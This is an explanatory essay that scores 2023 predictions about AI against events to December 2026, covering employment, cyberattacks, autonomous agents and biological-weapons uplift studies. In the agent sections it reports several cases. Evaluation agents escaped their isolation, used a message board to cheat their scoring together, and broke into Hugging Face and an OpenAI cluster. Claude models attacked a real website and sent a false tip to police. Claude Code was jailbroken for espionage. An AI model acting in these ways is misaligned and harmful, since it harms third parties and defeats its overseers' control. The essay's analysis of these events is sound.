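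CNN covered the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* under the headline *14 million jobs worldwide will vanish in the next 5 years* (Horowitz). The article explained that this was a net figure with many causes, but the headline didn't. The figure also covered only 673 million people, about a fifth of the world's workers. Anyone who took the 14 million as a forecast about AI got the Forum's view backwards, because the Forum expected new technology to create more jobs than it eliminated. It named slow growth, shortages and inflation as the greatest risks.

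IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg in May 2023 that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office work such as human resources. IBM had about 26,000 people in such roles, and he said he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30% of them over five years. Reporters calculated that this meant 7,800 jobs, and some described it as a plan to replace that many people with AI, though Krishna had described only a possibility. Part of the reduction would come from not replacing people who left.

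Philip Jansen of the British telecoms company BT announced a firmer plan, to cut 40,000 to 55,000 of its 130,000 workers, including contractors, by 2030. Jansen attributed only about 10,000 of these cuts to AI and other automation, a share that the BBC's headline correctly gave as up to a fifth. Many of the other cuts would come when BT finished building its fibre network.

Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI, went much further. In mid-2023 he told the podcaster Peter Diamandis that there would be no programmers in five years. In July he told investors that most outsourced junior coders in India would be gone within a year or two.

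Some economists expected slow change. Paul Krugman wrote in the *New York Times* in March 2023 that LLMs shouldn't alter economic projections for the next year and probably shouldn't much alter those for the next decade. He reasoned from the long time businesses had taken to reorganise around electricity and computers.

| Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum: net loss of 14 million jobs | 2027 | Still open |
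| Krishna: AI replaces about 7,800 back-office workers at IBM | May 2028 | Still open. In May 2025 Krishna put the number at a few hundred, while IBM's total employment had grown |
| Jansen: BT sheds up to 55,000 workers, about 10,000 through AI and automation | 2030 | Still open |
| Mostaque: outsourced junior coders in India mostly gone | Mid-2025 | Failed. The four largest Indian outsourcing firms still employed well over a million people |
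| Mostaque: no programmers | Mid-2028 | Still open |
| Krugman: no large economic effect | 2033 | Still open |

Mostaque's five-year claim will be hard to score even in 2028. If it is read literally, a single working programmer would refute it. Mostaque may have meant that hardly anyone would write code by hand. That looks far more likely now that AI writes so much of it, but it could happen without any programmer losing a job. A fair test of the claim about jobs would be whether the number of people paid mainly to produce software had fallen by at least 90%, which seems very unlikely by mid-2028.

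The World Economic Forum's 2023 forecast records what employers expected in a gloomy year. The Forum's latest report projects 89 million net new jobs by 2032, with AI adding only 400,000 of them, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Jobs & economy*. The change suggests that these surveys largely reflect the mood of the time, though it doesn't prove the 2023 forecast wrong.

### Total employment

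The American job market was much weaker in November 2026 than its 4.0% unemployment rate suggests. The rate had fallen from 4.5% a year earlier, and the number of unemployed people from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But the labour force had also shrunk by a million, as Rainey (2026) pointed out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, so the number of people in work barely changed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

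Official figures show that the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, and the number who had stopped looking because they thought there were no jobs fell by 120,000. One month's figures are noisy, but these suggest that the shrinking labour force is not hiding the effects of AI on people who lost their jobs and gave up looking for another. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) quotes a simpler explanation from Bill Adams, a bank economist, who attributed the low need for new jobs to an ageing workforce and reduced immigration.

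If LLMs were replacing workers on a large scale, the mix of occupations should change unusually fast, and occupations exposed to AI should shrink. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), from the Budget Lab at Yale University, found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had begun before generative AI was widely used at work. It found no visible relationship between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. The researchers' Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, described the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release as a period of broad stability. Their analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

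This method would miss a 3% job loss in every occupation, because the mix of occupations would stay the same. It would also miss most changes in who gets hired within an occupation. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) raised the related possibility that AI's effects may appear as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

A reasonable test of the claim of mass job losses is whether LLMs had reduced total employment in some large economy by at least 1% by December 2026. On the American evidence, the claim failed. Few prominent people had predicted such losses by so early a date, however, so the result counts mainly against the popular reading of the exposure figures. Krugman and others who expected slow effects have been right so far about employment. Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated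 it* and noted that most forecasters had also expected no large effect on employment by then.

Still, that review's main finding was that nearly all of the same forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve. They may have been right about jobs partly because businesses take time to adopt new technology, in which case the effects on jobs could still come.

### Customer support and programming

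A single occupation could lose many jobs without much effect on the national total. Customer support and programming are likely candidates, since LLMs can answer routine questions and write code. But in Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant change up to December 2024 in the earnings or hours of customer support specialists or software developers who used chatbots.

When Stanford economists first examined American payroll records in August 2025, they found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, with no similar fall among older developers. It is still unclear whether LLMs have reduced the total number of developer jobs, since older developers could have gained jobs while the youngest lost them.

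Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable evidence about either occupation. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced layoffs, counted about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 for which employers cited AI, less than 5% of the year's total. Some of those employers had other reasons. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic, or whose sales are falling, will impress investors more by crediting AI for layoffs than by admitting the real cause. BT's plan is a useful comparison because Jansen, unlike most employers announcing layoffs, separated the cuts due to automation from those due to the end of a construction project.

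Announcements can also understate AI's effect, because a company that decides not to replace a departing employee has nothing to announce. Krishna described this in 2023, and the best evidence of an effect on young workers follows the same pattern.

### Young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updated the Stanford study in August with data up to June 2026. It used monthly records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using the scores that GPT-4 had produced for Eloundou and colleagues.

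Total employment in these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of other young workers (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

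Firms produced this gap by hiring fewer young people. Departures from exposed jobs also fell, at least as much as departures from other jobs. This helps explain why the change is nearly invisible in national totals, as does the fact that workers this young make up less than a tenth of the sample.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic on how people use its Claude models. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people used Claude to do tasks for them rather than to learn or improve their own work. The relationship weakened steadily with age. One possible reason is that LLMs are better at the textbook knowledge new graduates bring than at what people learn on the job.

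#### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have reduced entry-level hiring even without AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

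In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain why entry-level jobs in exposed occupations did so much worse. Their August study tests this by adjusting for several rival explanations. The figures compare young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Adjusted for | Gap, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
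|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The measure of sensitivity to rates is imperfect, since it comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. But the gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall, so interest rates are unlikely to be the main cause.

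Over-hiring by technology companies doesn't explain the gap either. The gap was nearly the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they left out technology firms. A broader pandemic boom in exposed occupations of all kinds, followed by a return to normal, explains only part of the fall. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by 30. The fall had reversed the boom by about November 2022, and the other 17 points came afterwards.

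Education is a more serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the adjustment removes a rival cause and the lower figure is closer to the truth. But if employers need fewer graduates because LLMs now supply textbook knowledge, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Statistics alone can't show which explanation is right. Among occupations that employ few graduates, those exposed to AI declined while others grew, which supports the AI explanation. After all three adjustments, however, the remaining gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

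The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the margin of error for the survey's estimate included zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

#### Denmark and the class of 2026

Most of these studies compare exposed occupations with others, without data on which employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard collected that data by surveying 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support specialists and journalists. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how these changed after ChatGPT's release for people who used chatbots and similar people who didn't. They found no effect on average earnings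 or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2% up to December 2024.

They also found that young people's employment had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots. If AI had caused the decline by letting firms do without junior staff, young people's employment should have fallen fastest at the firms that used AI most.

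This is the best evidence against blaming AI, but it has limits. About 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to support it, which makes the comparison less clear. The comparison might also miss firms that stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to improve, or because rivals that use AI have taken their customers. The records stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents could do much office work, and the American gap has widened since then.

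In the summer of 2026, several business leaders expected new graduates to struggle. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that their unemployment could be the highest in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked the national survey data for June to August and found no spike in unemployment among them. Recent graduates did no worse than usual compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees, even counting as unemployed those who wanted a job but weren't looking.

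This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll data. A graduate who becomes a shop manager because they can't get a job as a programmer is employed, but still worse off. The surveys also have small samples, so they could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

The claim that LLMs would reduce entry-level hiring is therefore still unresolved. Young people's employment has clearly fallen behind in exposed occupations at large American firms. AI is probably one of the causes, since neither interest rates nor the end of the pandemic boom would explain why the gap is linked to automated tasks. But AI could account for most of the 18-point gap or almost none of it. Payroll and workplace data from 2025 and 2026 that identify which firms use AI, as the Danish records do, would narrow that range considerably.

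## Cyberattacks and autonomous agents

Employers have been slow to reorganise work around LLMs. In early 2023, many security specialists expected criminals to move faster, because they don't have to retrain staff or consult a legal department. Other people worried more that agents might do damage nobody had asked for. Agents are models set up to pursue a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

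### What people expected criminals to do

In February 2023 BlackBerry, which sells protection against cyberattacks, published a survey of 1,500 IT managers in North America, Britain and Australia. About half (51%) expected a successful cyberattack credited to ChatGPT within a year. That figure can't be read as the probability of an attack, because the survey didn't establish how confident any of the managers were.

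Europol warned in March that ChatGPT could help criminals write convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. It added that people with little technical knowledge could use the chatbot to produce malicious code. OpenAI described more limited abilities in the system card, the safety document it published with GPT-4. It found the model useful for drafting phishing emails and explaining some security flaws, but no better than existing tools at breaking into systems.

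In June 2023 Jacob Steinhardt predicted that language models would be superhuman at hacking by 2030. He reasoned that it is easy to check whether an attack has worked, and that a model can search far more code for flaws than a person can. He also expected that many copies of one model could attack large numbers of targets at once. In late 2023 Jai Bhavnani predicted that more than 90% of smart contracts would "get exploited" within three years through flaws found by AI.

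### What people expected agents to do

Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could acquire money and computing power, copy itself to other machines and avoid being shut down. The model was ineffective at these tasks. The team that ran the test later became METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, said in February 2023 that ChatGPT's risks were bounded because it only responded to what a user typed. He thought developers would soon be tempted to build "proactive systems" that answered people's emails and took actions for them, which would be much riskier.

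At the end of March 2023, a game developer released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user supplied a goal, and the model wrote a list of tasks, attempted them with tools such as web search, and revised the list. In April an anonymous user told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It got a lot of alarmed press coverage, but it only looked up nuclear weapons and posted some threats on Twitter.

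Yoshua Bengio gave the fullest argument in May, in an essay on how "rogue" AIs might arise, meaning autonomous systems that could do catastrophic harm to much of humanity. A person might deliberately give a capable system a destructive goal. A system might also have an ordinary but badly specified goal, or seek power and resources because these help with almost any goal. Bengio gave no date for when this might happen. Steinhardt's essay discussed only people misusing models, and a reader objected that it left out models that misbehave on their own.

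### Why the first agents failed

Auto-GPT often repeated itself or strayed from its task, partly because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing a 20-step task and a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step task.

| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
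|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step from 5% to 1% makes a 100-step task about 60 times more likely to succeed. So a fairly steady improvement in models can look like a sudden jump in what agents can do.

Repairing mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. An agent that errs on 5% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors performs like one that errs on 0.5%. If a person instead checks the work every 20 steps and reruns any 20-step stretch that failed, an agent that errs on 5% of steps and repairs no errors itself needs about 14 stretches on average to finish a 100-step task. Without those checks, it would need about 170 attempts at the whole task on average.

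A low success rate is also less of a problem for attackers than for most users. An assistant that books the wrong flight 99 times in 100 is useless, but an attacker needs only one success. At a 0.6% success rate per attempt, 500 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that can't do some step will usually fail there every time, and hundreds of failures may alert the defenders.

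The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take an expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The institute credits newer models that reason step by step and better "scaffolds", the software that lets a model use tools and divide up its work. On a set of cyber tasks, the institute's own best scaffold did as well as an ordinary one while using about 13% as much text.

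In early 2023, models could complete hacking tasks that would take an expert less than 10 minutes. By mid-2025 they could complete tasks that would take over an hour, and this length had doubled at least every eight months or so. The institute also tested models on 11 simplified tasks related to self-copying, the kind of test that GPT-4 had failed. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models in summer 2025 succeeded over 60% of the time. They were better at getting money and computing power than at keeping a copy running on a new machine. The institute had seen no model try to copy itself without being prompted.

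### Criminals and spies

In January 2023, before Europol's warning, the security company Check Point found people on hacking forums sharing simple malicious programs they had written with ChatGPT. Some had little programming experience. At the end of the year, Chinese police announced that they had arrested four people for locking a company's computers and demanding a ransom. The suspects reportedly admitted using ChatGPT to improve their software.

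State hackers used language models in similar ways. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had shut down accounts linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, whose users had mostly wanted help with research, translation, phishing and small pieces of code. This help was useful but fell far short of carrying out an attack, and OpenAI thought its models gave the hackers only a limited advantage over tools they already had.

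That changed in 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September. Anthropic was highly confident that the attackers worked for the Chinese state. They jailbroke its programming agent, Claude Code, and used it against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a small number of them.

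People chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude. Claude then examined the victims' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported public information as secret. A few well-placed checks take little effort and can stop such errors from compounding.

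The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did without accounting for difficulty, and choosing whom to attack may matter more than thousands of routine requests. Only Anthropic could see Claude's part in the operation. Even so, the operation was clearly more autonomous than the cases the company had reported a few months earlier, in which people directed the attack throughout. The earlier reports of ChatGPT writing bits of malware aren't really comparable.

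### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case of harm that nobody had asked for began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on several models with weaker safeguards than in its products. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated computer and break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. Many agents instead reached the internet, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Other agents gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI itself.

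Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The agents seldom gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack.

OpenAI commissioned an outside investigation, for which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

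The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the evaluation was scored. Many had already cheated to get the hidden answer, but expected the scoring program to reject an answer found that way. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check for this, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Greenblatt found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

This fits Bengio's second route quite well. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised. At least one hesitated until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a deadline.

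But OpenAI had told these agents to hack something, and had reduced the safeguards that might have stopped them from hacking the wrong target. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about how an agent would behave when given an ordinary office task, such as arranging a meeting. The agents were also trying to pass a test, a much less ambitious goal than what Bengio's essay describes.

The outside investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, although agents had used message boards in training since May and the intrusion at OpenAI continued after 13 July. OpenAI chose the scope and supplied the transcripts, and the investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its report. However, they took no payment, and their account agrees with OpenAI's on the main events.

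OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists this delay among the main findings. One OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how important the message board was.

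Before anyone knew who was responsible, Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the security industry had been forecasting, as Cyber Daily reported. The industry had mostly forecast criminals using agents, and to the victim this attack looked the same.

### Unintended actions by Claude

Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and another uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The main error was that someone had configured the test wrongly, giving Claude internet access when the testers had told it that it was in a simulation without any.

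In October Anthropic disclosed further cases from its evaluations and its staff's ordinary use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching restricted data, and getting around limits on Claude's web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

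Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier four, with minimal damage done. Companies have an interest in playing down such cases, but nothing known about these contradicts Anthropic's judgment. They matter mainly because they were so ordinary. One small model sent a false tip to the police through a web form, whereas the Hugging Face attack needed hundreds of agents and an unusually persistent model.

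### How well a model can attack a network

The UK AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. In 2025 models rarely got far. On one nine-stage range, they completed the easiest of the first three stages more and more often, but still rarely completed the other two. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

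The institute then built Zero Energy, a much harder range that imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

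| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least about 78%. If the attack took 100 steps, that would require a reliability of roughly 99.75% per step, counting a step as successful if the model repaired its error. Both models cost $10 or $11 an hour to run, so the newer one was cheaper per attack almost entirely because it was faster. At its median cost, 1,000 such attacks would cost $168,000, so the many simultaneous attacks Steinhardt described look affordable.

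The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and nobody was watching the network and responding. A configuration error also gave them more internal access at the start than the institute had intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. That made it easier to navigate but also gave the models fewer ways to get in.

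An earlier outside test suggests that the lack of defenders matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded in all the simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was hardly better at evading detection (52% against 51%), and it didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was also hardened, but the models started with a foothold inside it, so the two results are compatible. A version of the range with active defenders would be a better guide to real attacks.

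The institute's staff had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. Extending their eight-month doubling time from mid-2025 would have models completing tasks that take an expert four or five hours by December 2026. Nobody has measured how long human experts would need to break into Zero Energy, and the 15.4 hours is the model's own running time, so it isn't clear how far ahead of that trend the models are. The fastest run took just over five hours. Some news stories compared this with the five months the institute had needed to build and secure the range, which is a different task from breaking into it.

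### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BlackBerry's respondents: a successful attack credited to ChatGPT | February 2024 | Held up in part. Chinese police reported one, but ChatGPT only helped to improve the software |
| Europol: criminals could use LLMs for phishing and simple malicious code | None | Held up |
| Bhavnani: over 90% of smart contracts exploited | December 2026 | Failed |
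| Steinhardt: superhuman hacking | 2030 | Still open |
| Liang: proactive assistants carry much higher risks | None ("soon") | Held up |
| Bengio: autonomous AI could do catastrophic harm | None | Still open |

Bhavnani's forecast missed by a wide margin. Developers have created many millions of smart contracts, most of which hold nothing worth stealing, and there is no sign that attackers have exploited more than a small fraction of them. The words "get exploited" refer to actual attacks, though Bhavnani might have meant that AI could find a usable flaw in 90% of contracts. Someone could test that claim by running a leading model on a random sample.

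Steinhardt's forecast looks likely to come true early. OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy results support that rating. But "superhuman" is a stricter standard, and testing it would require a contest between the models and skilled human teams under the same conditions, preferably with defenders trying to stop both.

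The forecasts about deliberate misuse with near deadlines predicted too much too soon, and the one with a distant deadline may prove too cautious. LLMs gave criminals only modest help for about two years after early 2023, but by autumn 2025 they were giving well-resourced attackers more than modest help.

These forecasts all describe attackers using AI, but attackers could also exploit an AI that the victim uses. Thieves who hijacked an assistant that a company had connected to its accounts wouldn't need their own model, so keeping criminals away from the leading models wouldn't stop them.

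Predictions about harmful acts that nobody requested are harder to score on timing, because the people who worried about such acts rarely gave dates. Liang's prediction that developers would want proactive systems came true almost at once, but more than three years passed before one of those systems caused a major incident. The incident still came sooner than some specialists had expected. One of the three outside investigators described the attack as a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in the Planned Obsolescence post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

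In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasised ordinary security holes and played down runaway machines. The Hugging Face incident supports the first half of that view, since the agents got in through security holes, but not the second, since no person had sent them. People who expected a rogue system to pursue some grand aim of its own were also only partly right, because the agents were trying to find out how their test was scored.

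We can't yet compare how often criminal misuse and unintended behaviour cause harm. The known cases of unintended behaviour come mostly from two companies that searched their own records and published what they found. Criminals don't report their own attacks, and if they use a downloaded model, their victims may never learn that AI was involved.

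## Help with biological weapons

The evidence on whether LLMs help people build biological weapons is mostly indirect, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build one and very few people have ever tried. Hacking is much easier to study, since researchers can test it safely on a practice network and criminals have used LLMs for it often enough to leave a record.

### A forecast with a deadline and a condition

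The forecast about this risk that is easiest to check came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts examined whether models could supply the specialised knowledge that an attacker couldn't find on Google or in textbooks. The models of the time supplied some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably".

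Amodei extrapolated to the models he expected in "2-3 years" and saw "a substantial risk" that, without "appropriate guardrails and mitigations", they would "be able to fill in all the missing pieces". He said this "could greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for a large biological attack.

The forecast therefore fell due between July 2025 and July 2026. It is a claim about ability rather than harm. Amodei's written testimony predicts that, without safeguards, models would give many more people the knowledge needed for an attack, but not that anyone would carry one out. His spoken version was looser. The passage quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* omits the condition about safeguards and refers to "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", which a senator could easily have taken as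 a prediction of attacks.

Amodei reasoned partly from trends. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, that chip speed doubled every one or two years, and that training methods became twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates mean that the effective computing power used for training grew roughly 6 to 20 times a year. They don't show how powerful a model must be to guide a novice through laboratory work. Amodei relied for that on Anthropic's biology study, whose details he offered to senators only in private.

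### Information or skill

Sceptics replied that attackers were held back by a lack of practical skill, not a lack of information. Much of the relevant science was already public, but laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. Sceptics therefore expected a chatbot that explained the textbooks better to make little difference.

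Anthropic argued that a capable model, unlike a website, could separate reliable information from misleading information, pass on some of the tacit knowledge, and help in real time when something went wrong. The two sides disagreed mainly about how far coaching from a model can replace practice.

The first controlled tests came out in January 2024. RAND asked 15 small teams to role-play attackers planning a biological attack over several weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had an LLM. Experts scored the plans for feasibility and found no significant difference between the two groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, lists a p-value of 0.64 for this design. If LLMs made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time.

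OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave them all internet access and half of each group GPT-4 as well. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

These results supported the sceptics at the time, but they came from 2023 models, and Amodei's forecast was about models in 2025 and 2026. Both tests also involved only written work, so they couldn't show whether hands-on skill was the real barrier.

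### Risks that companies could no longer rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against help with biological and chemical weapons. It added them because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it hadn't established that it was. In Anthropic's trial, people did 2.53 times as well with Opus 4 as without it, compared with 1.70 times for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.

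OpenAI followed in June, when it announced that it expected its next models to reach the "high" risk level in its safety policy, according to the online research summary *Bioweapons*. Models at that level could give novices meaningful help they wouldn't otherwise have. In July, OpenAI applied the matching safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that could operate a computer, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

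Both decisions came almost exactly two years after Amodei's testimony. They are evidence that help with biological weapons had become a serious possibility, but not that the models could provide it. Safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users, so publicity is unlikely to be the only reason for the decisions.

By September 2026, the doubts extended from novices to professionals. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models had clearly been well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It could not give the same assurance about its current models, and it had restricted Claude Fable 5 from answering a wide range of biological questions whose answers have both peaceful and harmful uses.

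*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That estimate rose to 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

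The experts also thought that precautions would reduce the risk. Their median estimate of it was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

Models helped novices a great deal with written tasks. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan, compared with people who had only the internet. Success rates would differ by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54% of the group with a model had too. If 50% had, it would mean 82%.

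The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a similar result on eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. About nine in ten participants with LLMs reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest test of practical work ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble the steps needed to make a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,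 with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The trial therefore nearly met Amodei's condition that there be no guardrails.

Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues did find signs of a smaller benefit. The LLM group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

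A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups, but so few people in either group finished that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

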